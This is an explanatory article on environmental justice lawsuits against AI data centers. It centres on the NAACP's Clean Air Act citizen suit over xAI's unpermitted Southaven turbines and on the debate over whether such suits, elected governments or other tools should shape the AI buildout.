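# Environmental justice lawsuits and public influence over AI development

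## Citizen suits, environmental justice and the spread of AI data centers

In environmental justice lawsuits against AI data centers, nearby residents, or groups acting for them, challenge the centers' pollution, noise, water use or official approvals. Most of the cases are American, and most date from 2025 and 2026, when companies began building data centers faster than power grids could connect them. Supporters value the suits as one of the few ways ordinary people can affect the AI buildout. Opponents argue that elected governments should decide what companies may build, and also that pollution law is too narrow a tool for governing AI.

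The central legal tool is the citizen suit, in which a private person or group sues to enforce an environmental statute against a violator, as Congress expressly allows. Congress wrote the first federal version into the Clean Air Act in 1970 to supplement the work of agencies that lacked the resources to police every polluter and to push the executive branch to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026). Most major federal pollution laws now have a similar clause. Plaintiffs have filed more than 2,000 such suits in five decades, according to the Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection*, a note from Wake Forest University.

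### How a citizen suit works

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, allows "any person", including individuals, associations, and state and local governments, to sue over air pollution. They can sue a polluter that is violating an emission limit or a regulator's order, or that has done so repeatedly. They can also sue anyone who builds, or proposes to build, a major new source of pollution without a preconstruction permit, which imposes pollution controls on the source, or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to do something the Act makes mandatory.

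Someone who wants to sue over an emission limit must first notify the EPA, the state and the alleged violator, then wait 60 days. The wait gives the company time to comply and the government time to take over, which it sometimes does. In 2025 a Texas group notified plastics manufacturers that it planned to sue under the similar clause in the Clean Water Act, and the state filed its own case before the group could, as the group's lawyers recount in Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*.

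Section 304 requires notice before suits over emission limits and orders, and before suits against the EPA, but it does not list suits over a missing preconstruction permit. A plaintiff with only that claim can argue for suing without notice. Few lawyers would want to rely on that argument, because the same facts often support an emission-limit claim as well. The Act defines an emission limit to include "any requirement to obtain a permit as a condition of operations."

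Under the diligent prosecution bar, a citizen suit cannot proceed if the EPA or the state is already suing over the same violation and pursuing the case seriously, though in federal court the would-be plaintiff has a right to join the government's case. The clause refers to a civil action "in a court of the United States or a State", so on its face it does not block a citizen suit when a regulator merely negotiates an administrative order with the company.

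Plaintiffs must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a general intention to travel someday to see endangered animals was not a sufficient injury. A group that sues a data center therefore needs members who live close enough to be harmed by it.

A plaintiff who wins can obtain an injunction, a court order that can require the defendant to get a permit, install pollution controls, or shut off equipment until it complies. Because these cases can take years, plaintiffs may ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct while the case is pending. The court can require the plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A neighborhood group could not afford a bond that covered the full losses from idling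 a data center, but courts have often required only a token sum from environmental plaintiffs.

The court can also impose civil penalties under the Clean Air Act. The maximum, originally $25,000 per day for each violation, is now $124,426, according to the eCFR. A single violation that lasted a hundred days could therefore cost up to about $12.4 million. The money goes into a Treasury fund for the EPA's air enforcement, though the judge may direct up to $100,000 to projects that improve public health or the environment. Plaintiffs can have standing to seek these penalties even though they receive none of the money. The Supreme Court held in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, that penalties for an ongoing violation help the plaintiffs by discouraging the defendant from continuing it.

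Plaintiffs can recover their litigation costs but not damages. The court may order one side to pay the other's expenses, including reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, which makes it feasible for a nonprofit firm to take these cases. A neighbor who wants compensation for illness or a fall in the value of a house has to sue under state law, which section 304 leaves intact. Many cases end earlier, in a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The EPA and the Justice Department get 45 days to comment before a judge may sign one.

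Citizen suits matter more when the government brings few cases of its own. Earthjustice, which represents plaintiffs and is not neutral, counts 21 federal civil enforcement cases for 2025, less than a third of the number for the same period of 2024. The Justice Department also tried to end a citizen suit that the NAACP had filed against Elon Musk's company xAI, but a judge rejected the attempt, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

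### Environmental justice

Environmental justice is both a movement and a principle. The principle is that pollution should not fall mainly on poor and minority communities, and that the people who live with it should have a say in the decisions that cause it. Philosophers call these two ideas distributive and procedural justice. The EPA long used the phrases "fair treatment" and "meaningful involvement" for roughly the same ideas.

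Distributive and procedural justice can fail separately or together. A town might vote, after open hearings, for a plant whose smoke drifts over its poorest district, which is a distributive failure. A state might force a plant on a rich suburb without a hearing, which is a procedural one. Both have failed around the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center, which stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, Tennessee. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to map where nitrogen dioxide had risen. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. The pollution is unequally distributed, since three quarters of these residents are Black, compared with 52% in the surrounding Tennessee county and 33% in the Mississippi one, and 27% are below the poverty line, compared with 18% and 10%. Procedurally,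 about two thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, but Mississippi officials allowed the turbines. The area also has no regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide, so residents lack the official readings they would need to complain effectively.

Under section 304, a plaintiff has to prove a violation, and the race or income of the neighbors is not part of the proof. A plant with every permit in order can be unjust in both senses and still be safe from a citizen suit, and a wealthy white suburb can use section 304 as readily as South Memphis can. The term "environmental justice lawsuit" usually describes who is suing and why, while the legal claim itself may be a technical argument about permits.

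### Why data centers cause local disputes

A data center is a building or campus full of servers. AI data centers supply compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run their models. People anywhere can use the resulting chatbots, but most of the nuisance stays near the site.

Much of the trouble starts with data centers' demand for electricity. US data centers used about 4.7% of the nation's power in 2024, and Qiang and colleagues cite projections of 9.5 to 15.3% for 2030, driven mainly by AI. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so some developers generate their own power on site, usually from gas. By the middle of 2026, they had 189 gigawatts of gas capacity in development to feed data centers directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. For comparison, the largest US nuclear unit has a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. Some of these gas plants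 may never be built, but nearly half of the proposed generating technology consists of engines and simple turbines that pollute more per unit of electricity than an ordinary modern gas plant.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form nitrogen dioxide and contribute to ozone and fine particles, all of them harmful to breathe. How much they emit can be hard to establish. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to estimate emissions at Southaven of 870 kg an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the 47 kg they would expect from the permanent, better-controlled turbines the state has permitted there. Qiang and colleagues estimated only about 216 kg an hour for April to July, based on a list of the machines, their typical emissions and their running time.

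The estimates for Southaven differ fourfold, partly because of a correction. Gauld and colleagues found that their method underestimated emissions at seven power plants with stack monitors, so they multiplied their Southaven estimate by 1.78. Even their uncorrected figure, 489 kg, is more than twice the engineering estimate, which Qiang and colleagues checked against gas deliveries to the site. By either estimate, emissions are several times what the permanent plant could lawfully release. The turbines run without continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, so nobody outside the company can settle which estimate is closer.

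The harm also extends beyond the visible plume. In the same study, the rise in nitrogen dioxide had fallen by half about 4 km from the turbines, but half of the modeled deaths from fine particles occurred more than about 150 km away. Most of the people harmed by such a plant may therefore never consider themselves its neighbors.

Sites that draw their power from the grid still need backup, typically from diesel generators. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that these emit relatively large amounts of nitrogen oxides and particles close to the ground. The generators are idle on most days, but the worry is that many of them may start at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a transmission line fault in the Northern Virginia area took roughly 3.8 gigawatts of data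 center load off the grid. Batteries carry part of the load in such an event, so 3.8 gigawatts is an upper bound on what diesel could have supplied.

Data centers use water for cooling, and a large one consumes roughly 2 million liters a day, according to *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of data center litigation by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Most of the political anger is about the volume of water used, but the lawsuits have mostly concerned contamination. When water evaporates in a cooling system, the salts and nitrates in it stay behind and become more concentrated, and the operator must flush them out somewhere.

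Noise from fans and turbines has also led to lawsuits. In one proposed class action, the plaintiffs seek to represent more than 10,000 people who they say live with loud, low-frequency sound and vibration from a power plant that serves a data center. That plant is also xAI's, but Arnold & Porter report similar class actions around the country.

### Other routes to court

Citizen suits cover only violations of particular pollution statutes, and opponents of data centers have several other grounds on which to sue.

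Environmental review laws, such as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for federal decisions and state counterparts like California's CEQA, require a study of a project's effects before officials approve it. If officials skipped the study or did it badly, a plaintiff can ask a court to send the approval back. Civil rights law, chiefly Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have had to prove that the discrimination was intentional. They cannot sue over disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on one racial group, whether or not anyone intended it. Nuisance is the common-law claim that a neighbor's conduct unreasonably interferes with the use of one's property or with public comfort, so it suits complaints about noise. Zoning suits challenge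 a local decision to allow a data center on a particular site, often on procedural grounds. For example, a Virginia court struck down three rezonings because the county had not made the proposed ordinances available for inspection in time.

Zoning suits are the most common kind, according to Arnold & Porter, and both opponents and developers of data centers file them. Many local governments have adopted moratoriums, temporary bans on approving or building data centers, and developers have sued to overturn several of them. One tracker counted 80 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025.

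### What the public can contest

"Public contestation over AI development" here means any attempt by people outside the AI companies to use courts, hearings, permits or elections to change, delay or stop what the companies do. Such an attempt can have three targets, and arguments about data center suits often go wrong by confusing them.

Neighbors may want to change how a site runs, for example with filters on the turbines, limits on generator hours, quieter fans or a different source of water. Section 304 works well for this, and a company that meets the demand keeps its data center and all its compute.

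Disputes can also concern where a data center is built. Residents who want no data center at all will look to zoning, environmental review and moratoria. If they win, the project may move elsewhere and pollute there instead. That is a success for those residents, but the distribution of pollution may be just as unfair as before, or more so, depending on who lives near the new site.

The last is what AI the companies develop: which models, how large, how soon and for what uses. The Clean Air Act gives plaintiffs no claim over any of this. A company would need the same permit for the same turbines if they powered an aluminum smelter, and a judge who finds a violation can order changes to the turbines but not to a model. These suits can influence the AI only by making compute scarcer, later or more expensive. The size of that effect depends on whether the company has spare capacity elsewhere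 and how fast it can replace what it loses.

The plaintiffs' motives may not fit these divisions. Arnold & Porter observe that local opposition may come from environmental worries or from broader political and economic objections, and that either can lead to a zoning dispute. A resident who objects to AI itself still has to plead dust, noise or a defective public notice, because those are the injuries a court can consider. The NAACP is asking the court to shut down xAI's unpermitted turbines, require pollution controls and impose penalties, but its requests do not cover Grok, the chatbot that the turbines help to power.

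## The view that lawsuits give affected communities real leverage

The groups behind the Southaven suit argue that going to court gives residents power over a company that could otherwise ignore them. The plaintiff is the NAACP, the civil rights organization, represented by two nonprofit law firms, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls clean-air permits a "safety belt" for the surrounding neighborhoods rather than red tape. Earthjustice describes citizen suits as a backstop, and often a last resort, for communities whose regulators fail to hold polluters to account.

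Supporters of this view argue that regulators often decline to act, that communities can sue even without local political power, that a judge has to respond while an agency can stay silent, and that a court can order things a public hearing cannot.

### Why go to court

In July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's environmental agency that it could run gas turbines in Southaven without permits. Four days later the agency agreed in a two-paragraph letter, reasoning that the turbines were "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and that each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the agency had no power to grant this exemption, because federal law treats such turbines as stationary sources. The EPA confirmed in January 2026 that turbines like these need permits, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Even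 so, neither the EPA nor the state was suing xAI when the NAACP filed its case in April.

One letter is not enough to show that regulators often decline to act, though by Earthjustice's count federal enforcement cases fell by more than two thirds in 2025. A regulator may also hold back because it thinks the company is complying, as Mississippi's apparently did. The advocates' argument still holds in that case, because without a citizen suit the agency's reading of the law would have been final in practice, whether or not it was right.

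Residents had tried the political process. Hundreds of them filled a state hearing on xAI's plans, according to the NAACP (2026). Mississippi still approved the company's permanent power plant on March 10. The NAACP complained at the time that the meeting was held on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. Most people living under the pollution plume are in Tennessee and cannot vote in Mississippi.

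Under section 304, a group can sue without majority support on the permit board, as long as it has members close enough to be harmed. One NAACP member in the complaint is a nurse who rented a home less than a mile from the turbines and wore earplugs at night to sleep through the noise.

She did need lawyers. The Southern Environmental Law Center has more than 160 legal and policy experts, and Earthjustice, which does not charge its clients, has taken on more than 70 legal matters involving data centers, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. A town that cannot get a group like these to take its case has the same right to sue but may be unable to use it. Lawsuits let residents act without relying on local officials, but residents still rely on a small number of nonprofit lawyers.

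An agency that decides not to enforce the law usually doesn't have to explain why, and courts seldom review the decision, but a judge has to rule on the motions that the parties file. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, and the Justice Department both asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, and both lost. SpaceX's loss was the more recent, and Ireland (2026) reported it in November in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. However, judges don't have to rule quickly. The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May, and the hearing planned for August 24 did not take place that day.

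In Southaven, a court order could address pollution that the permit hearing could not. The March decision concerned a future plant with 41 turbines, and the permit covered none of the turbines already running. If the residents had won, they would have blocked a plant with mandatory emission limits without affecting the unpermitted turbines. The NAACP is suing over those turbines, seeking a shutdown, pollution controls, and an order making xAI offset the harm they have done. By the NAACP's estimate, proper controls could cut nitrogen oxides from the uncontrolled turbines by 90% or more.

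### Where the leverage comes from

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose information, because once a case is under way each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. In Southaven, the plaintiffs gathered much of their evidence before they had that power, from public records, satellite pictures and thermal photographs taken from the air. But the suit did lead xAI to disclose how much it relied on the turbines. In arguing against a shutdown, the company told the court that without them Grok "would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026).

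Plaintiffs who win may learn more, because a company that applies for a major-source permit has to model its effect on local air quality and open the application to public comment. Some advocates want disclosure without a lawsuit. In *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers* (Farah, 2025), Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity says local governments should be able to demand information from developers. Andy Bockis, a lawyer who represents developers, replies that developers may not know a project's details while they are still waiting for approvals.

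Suits can also delay a company's projects. Chips bring in no revenue while they wait for power, and they lose value as newer ones arrive. SpaceX warns in its *S-1/A*, its filing to sell shares to the public, that delays could hurt its ability to meet contracts and raise money, and it lists permitting among the possible causes. This is weak evidence that the company is worried, since the warning covers rockets as well as data centers and companies put every risk they can think of in such filings. Bockis told Farah that projects generally move faster when developers respond early to local concerns. That remark is more telling because it comes from the developers' side.

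Filing a citizen suit does not itself stop the activity it challenges, however, and the Southaven turbines kept running after the NAACP sued. Zoning and environmental review suits are more likely to cause delay because they contest an approval that the project needs, and lenders may hesitate while that approval is in doubt.

The NAACP needs a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines before trial. It has to show that it is likely to win, that its members are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. It argues that its members are breathing the pollution now, that money cannot undo the damage, and that Congress settled the balance of hardship when it prohibited building without a permit. xAI says a sudden loss of power would cause "catastrophic harms" to the company and to hundreds of millions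 of users. The Justice Department adds that the military uses Grok.

xAI's dependence on the turbines therefore helps both sides. It makes an injunction a frightening prospect for the company, but it also gives the judge a reason to refuse one, or to grant something milder, such as a deadline for installing controls.

Plaintiffs can also threaten companies with liability. The NAACP points out that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it sincerely believed it was exempt. Under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later does not excuse having built without one. Neighbors can add claims under state law, as some in Southaven have done over noise.

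### What a year of penalties would cost

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to about $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). At that rate, one violation that lasted a year could cost about $45 million, or roughly 0.2% of the value of the Southaven project, which SuperTalk Mississippi describes as a $20 billion data center. If the judge counted a separate violation for each of the 27 turbines in the complaint, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or 6%. These totals and percentages are this report's own calculations.

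The plaintiffs may have trouble getting a court to count each turbine as a separate violation. The NAACP's claim that xAI needed a major-source permit depends on treating the turbines as a single plant, because the threshold is 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The turbines could emit about 1,700 tons together, but an average of only 63 tons each. If the plant is one source, the failure to get that permit looks like one violation. The plaintiffs have a better argument for counting turbines under Mississippi's separate rule, which requires construction permits for smaller sources too. Either way, the penalty figures are maximums. The Act tells judges to consider a company's good faith when they set a penalty, and xAI can point to the state's letter.

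The penalties look even smaller next to the income from the computers. Anthropic, another AI developer, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. That contract is for Colossus 1, a data center a few miles from the one that the Southaven turbines power, so it gives only a rough idea of what an outage would cost. The contract works out at about $41 million a day, so a year of penalties for one violation would equal slightly more than one day's income from it, and a year at the 27-turbine rate would equal about a month's.

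The injunction is therefore the remedy that gives the plaintiffs leverage. xAI could treat even the largest of these penalties as a cost of getting its data center running early, but a long shutdown would take away the income that made the risk worth taking.

The threat of a shutdown also gives plaintiffs something to trade in a settlement. To keep its power on, a company might accept a firm removal date, air monitors near homes or payments for local health projects. A consent decree can also include terms that a judge could not have ordered after a trial.

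So far, xAI has made a deal with the state, and the NAACP was not a party to it. In July 2026 xAI's subsidiary signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, which covers 69 turbines. The company must remove them all by July 2027 and may run 13 of them past the original 12-month limit, News From The States reports. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order allows another year of illegal pollution. If the lawsuit created leverage, the state used it. The suit may have hastened the deal, but xAI had described the turbines as temporary from the start.

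### Whether a company will pay or keep building

The argument also depends on the premise that delay hurts an AI company enough to change what it does. That premise is the argument's weakest point, and xAI's behavior is evidence against it.

Residents had already fought xAI over Colossus 1, where the company ran turbines without permits. It eventually obtained a permit there that limits nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. It then ran turbines without permits in Southaven too, after an executive had told a public meeting that xAI would be "copying and pasting" its approach. Southaven had 27 turbines when the NAACP sent its notice of intent to sue in February 2026, 33 by mid-April and 69 by July. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX's share filing disclosed nearly $3 billion of investment in gas turbines for its data centers.

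xAI waited more than six months for the permit for its permanent plant. At the rate Anthropic pays, six months of computing brings in $7.5 billion. By the author's calculation, the maximum penalty for running unpermitted turbines over the same period would be about $23 million for one violation, or $610 million for 27. The $7.5 billion is income, not profit, and xAI might have found another source of power while it waited. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a company expecting to pay the maximum penalty could reasonably decide to build before it had a permit.

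An injunction alone does not close this gap, because it stops future operation but leaves the company with what it has already earned. Its value as a deterrent depends on how soon it comes. In Southaven, the court will have less to shut down as the permanent plant replaces the temporary turbines, and nothing after July 2027 if xAI keeps to the state's schedule. The NAACP could still win penalties for past operation, but those are the part of the case that xAI can most easily afford. The NAACP warns that letting the turbines run during the case would reward companies that build without permits and hope to "pay a penalty" later.

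Advocates can reasonably reply that xAI kept building despite letters and pending lawsuits, but no court had ordered it to stop. A court order might still work, and xAI's own prediction that one would be catastrophic suggests that it would matter a great deal.

The plaintiffs are also asking for something the company could do. xAI has already fitted its 14 smallest turbines with equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Adding such controls to the larger ones would take time, but it would cost much less than losing the data center's power. The threat of a shutdown is most useful for winning concessions that cost the company less than a shutdown would, and less useful to residents who want the data center gone.

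Mary Rock, an Earthjustice lawyer on the case, expects other AI companies to watch what xAI gets away with. A five-week court-ordered shutdown of a site that earns as much as Colossus 1 would cost its owner more than a full year of penalties at the 27-turbine rate. Such an order would give other developers a strong financial reason to get their permits first.

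## The view that elected governments should decide, not private plaintiffs

If the NAACP wins in Southaven, it will override officials who want the turbines to keep running. The Trump administration and Mississippi's governor oppose the suit. Unlike the NAACP, these officials can be voted out. On this view, elected officials and the agencies they oversee should decide how much pollution a community accepts in return for computing power.

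The view is easiest to defend where a regulator is already dealing with the polluter. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that challenges government regulation, represents a graphite maker in West Virginia that two conservation groups sued under the Clean Water Act. By the firm's account, the company has worked under agreements with the EPA and the state since 2020 and is finishing an upgrade on a state-supervised schedule. The groups still want penalties of up to $68,445 a day for each violation. If they win, other companies will have less reason to make such agreements, because a private plaintiff could later demand the penalties the regulator gave up. The Supreme Court raised the same worry in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987).

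### The national interest

In Southaven, the federal government opposed a citizen suit even though neither it nor the state had brought a case against xAI. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the NAACP was threatening national, economic and energy security.

Most of their evidence concerns the military. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer at the Department of War, told the court that Grok was one of four proprietary state-of-the-art models that could support national security work, and one of three suited to classified networks. He credited it with helping U.S. forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in one operation. In October xAI told an appeals court that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).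 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, made the economic case, writing that xAI's investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, as Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports.

The Justice Department's lawyers cited the president's policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", and Stanley warned that hindering xAI would make it harder for the military to "keep pace with adversaries". The reasoning is that rivals will keep adding compute while American companies wait for courts. Supporters of rapid data center construction often mention competition with China, but the department's motion does not name China.

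This evidence is a reason to protect the military's access to Grok, but the department asked the court to dismiss the entire case, including the penalties, which would not shut down any turbines. Even an injunction might not affect the military. xAI says the Southaven site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so if power ran short, the company could presumably drop some commercial work first. The government can also argue for protecting Grok when the judge weighs the public interest in an injunction. In October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

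The department's position does not depend on its evidence about Grok. Its lawyers told the court that judges should not review the government's reasons for declining to enforce a law, because such decisions require balancing many priorities. They have a point, since a trial judge in Mississippi is poorly placed to assess claims about targeting software. But the government is also xAI's customer, so it isn't neutral about how much pollution the company's neighbors should put up with.

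Congress also decided in advance how far emergencies could excuse pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt a plant from standards for toxic pollutants for two years at a time if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security justifies it. A governor can suspend parts of a state's air plan for up to four months if the president finds a severe enough energy emergency. Both powers require a formal presidential finding, and the Justice Department invoked neither in its motion. It instead asked to end the suit for reasons no court could examine.

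### The critique of procedure

Some people who want government to do more make a different argument for leaving these decisions to it. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley criticizes the formal steps an agency must complete before it can act, such as studies, consultations and court review. Lawyers usually defend these steps by saying they make agencies legitimate and keep special interests from controlling them. Bagley thinks both claims are overstated. He points out that congressional Republicans have proposed adding steps, such as oral hearings with cross-examination, because they expect agencies to regulate less as a result. He asks whether removing steps might then make it easier for government to protect people.

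Bagley traces the left's attachment to procedure partly to reformers of the 1960s and 1970s, who followed the civil rights movement in using lawsuits, in their case to get new environmental laws enforced. The citizen suit dates from the same period. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a similar argument to a wide audience in their book *Abundance* (2025), which blames shortages of housing and clean energy on rules and lawsuits that liberals once welcomed.

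The critique applies to data centers. Hundreds of millions of people may each benefit slightly from the AI that a site runs, but hardly any of them will attend a county hearing about it. A few hundred households next door have a strong reason to attend, and if they can find a lawyer, one defective step in the approval may be enough to stop the project. Epstein, in *Regulatory Pluralism*, argues that interest groups choose which rules the courts enforce by choosing which cases to bring, and that this gives power to people without formal accountability.

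But many of the people harmed by fine particles from the Southaven turbines also live far from the site, and they are no more likely than Grok's users to attend a hearing. Officials therefore can't learn much from turnout about either the total benefit or the total harm.

Procedure can also delay projects that would reduce pollution. In August 2026, a California appeals court partly sided with challengers to a geothermal power plant and lithium extraction facility in Imperial County, according to CEQA Developments (2026). The county had completed a full environmental review, but the court found no substantial evidence that the local utility could supply enough water for the project's expected 50 years. That is a serious objection in a desert county that depends on the Colorado River, but the ruling may delay a source of low-carbon power while the county redoes part of its analysis.

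Bagley's argument applies to some data center suits better than to others. He is writing about obstacles to government action, whereas a Clean Air Act permit is an obstacle to a company, and it comes with pollution limits. In a version of the argument written for the Niskanen Center, he says we should judge government agencies by how well they work. An agency that exempts a large polluter in a two-paragraph letter is not obviously working well.

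### Enforcing a rule and contesting an approval

Defenders of citizen suits reply that plaintiffs are enforcing a decision an elected government has already made. Congress required the permits and authorized private groups to sue over missing ones. If xAI has to stop its turbines until it gets a permit, the delay comes from the law and from the company's choice to build before getting one. In a suit over environmental review, by contrast, the plaintiff asks a court to undo an approval that officials have already given.

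The distinction mostly holds in Southaven. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), Judge Brown ruled on October 30 that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, which the state wrote and the EPA approved. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she can do so without deciding whether Grok is worth the pollution.

Mississippi's environmental agency complicated the matter by telling xAI in a letter that it needed no permit. From the company's perspective, the NAACP is also contesting an official decision. But the letter was not a permit, and the agency sent it without the public process that a permit involves.

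Imperial County is a test case for the other kind of suit. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a 330-megawatt data center of nearly a million square feet there, next to hundreds of homes. The developer, Sebastian Rucci, openly sought to avoid review under CEQA, California's environmental review law, and told KPBS (2026), San Diego's public broadcaster, "Our whole goal is speed." He and his supporters promise tax revenue and construction work in a poor, majority-Latino county, so blocking the project could also hurt people whom the environmental justice movement wants to help. Fox (2026) reported in *Huge data center project advances in Southern California* that the county's elected supervisors voted 4-1 in April 2026 to merge the five parcels the company wanted to build on.

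The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the county in court and won. In September Judge L. Brooks Anderholt halted the project and ruled that the county should have reviewed all of it before approving the merger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County AI Data Center Halted by Judge* (2026).

After seeing a draft of the ruling, lawyers for Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing filed *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026). They argued that the county had already decided the matter in 2017, when it adopted zoning that allows data centers on industrial land without special approval. They said the later approvals only checked the project against fixed criteria, and that a study could not change anything because officials had no power to make the data center smaller or quieter.

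Many permitting reformers want approvals to work this way, with elected officials setting general rules in advance and projects that meet them going ahead. According to the lawyers, Anderholt accepted in the draft that the zoning was in force, but treated the county's power to refuse a grading permit, or attach conditions to one, as enough to require a review.

The Imperial case also shows that the distinction is too simple. California's legislature wrote CEQA, so the city and the Sierra Club were enforcing a statute too, though against a government rather than a polluter. A more useful distinction is what the plaintiffs get if they win. The NAACP could get equipment that cuts the turbines' pollution, and the company could then keep running them. The plaintiffs in Imperial get a study, and the county will have to adopt feasible measures against any serious harms it finds. The county can then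 approve much the same data center, and opponents can sue again over the study's quality. Much of what they gain is delay, so the critique of procedure is stronger in Imperial than in Southaven.

Even in Imperial, leaving the decision to elected governments does not settle the dispute, because elected officials were on both sides. The City of Imperial told the court that it did not oppose responsible data centers with a transparent public process. In June the same county supervisors voted unanimously to freeze data center approvals for 45 days, after what KPBS's *Imperial County passes temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes as months of public outcry. They later extended the freeze by more than ten months. A court then told the county to set it aside because, according to Dodd's *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (2026), the county had not shown a current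 and immediate threat to the public.

Developers also sue public bodies. Rucci's company is suing the region's public water and power utility for access to Colorado River water.

Voters do have other ways to respond. Organizers at an April town hall collected signatures to recall two of the supervisors, according to *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026). People who think elections should settle these disputes can point to that effort, though a recall would come too late if the company had already built the data center.

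### When the government declines to enforce

Nobody voted to exempt the turbines in Southaven from permits, and the EPA, part of the administration that now opposes the suit, has since contradicted that exemption. Congress has not exempted data centers from the permit requirement. The conflict is therefore partly between two elected branches, since Congress passed a law that the president does not want to enforce against xAI. The Justice Department's lawyers repeated Mississippi's opinion that the turbines needed no permits but did not defend it, and they qualified their reference to violations with "assuming any occurred".

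In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, the group's Laura Thoms accuses the department of trying to take power from communities, the courts and Congress. People who think elected governments should decide will find the part about Congress hardest to answer, because Congress is elected.

The department has some support in the history of the 1970 Act. Its lawyers cite a Senate report that expected courts to dismiss some citizen suits even where an agency had not started a case. But the report left that decision to judges, who were to consider what the agency had done. By that standard, the West Virginia graphite maker has a better claim to dismissal than xAI had when the NAACP sued. xAI's position has improved since July, when the state ordered it to remove the turbines on a fixed schedule.

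The federal government could also have taken over the dispute without claiming the power to end it. During the notice period, it could have filed its own suit against xAI and settled on terms that kept Grok running. The diligent prosecution bar would then have blocked much of the NAACP's suit, and the public would have had a chance to comment on the settlement. The department replies that the Constitution does not let Congress require the president to bring one case in order to stop another.

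If the administration thinks data centers should run without these permits, it can ask Congress to change the law. Until Congress does, people who want elected governments to decide have to explain why an official who declines to apply a statute has a better claim to represent voters than the legislature that passed it.

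## The view that pollution suits are too narrow to govern AI

Some people hope the NAACP wins its Southaven lawsuit but doubt that such cases can do much to govern AI, because pollution law gives plaintiffs no claim over the models that a site trains.

### A clean site and a dangerous model

A data center could run on nuclear power, cool its servers quietly and have every permit it needs while its owner trains a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The neighbors couldn't bring a citizen suit, because nobody would be violating a pollution limit, and they would have no nuisance claim, because nothing would disturb them. A zoning challenge would also fail if officials had followed the rules when they approved the site.

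Environmental review may not cover how AI is used, because the Supreme Court has read NEPA as a law about the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), a residents' group wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, where another reactor had partly melted down in 1979. The Court held that NEPA did not require this, because the harm came from fear of an accident rather than from a change in the residents' surroundings. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that an agency could approve a railway in Utah without studying the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. What people might do with an AI model is at least as remote from the building where it was trained as the drilling and refining were from the railway.

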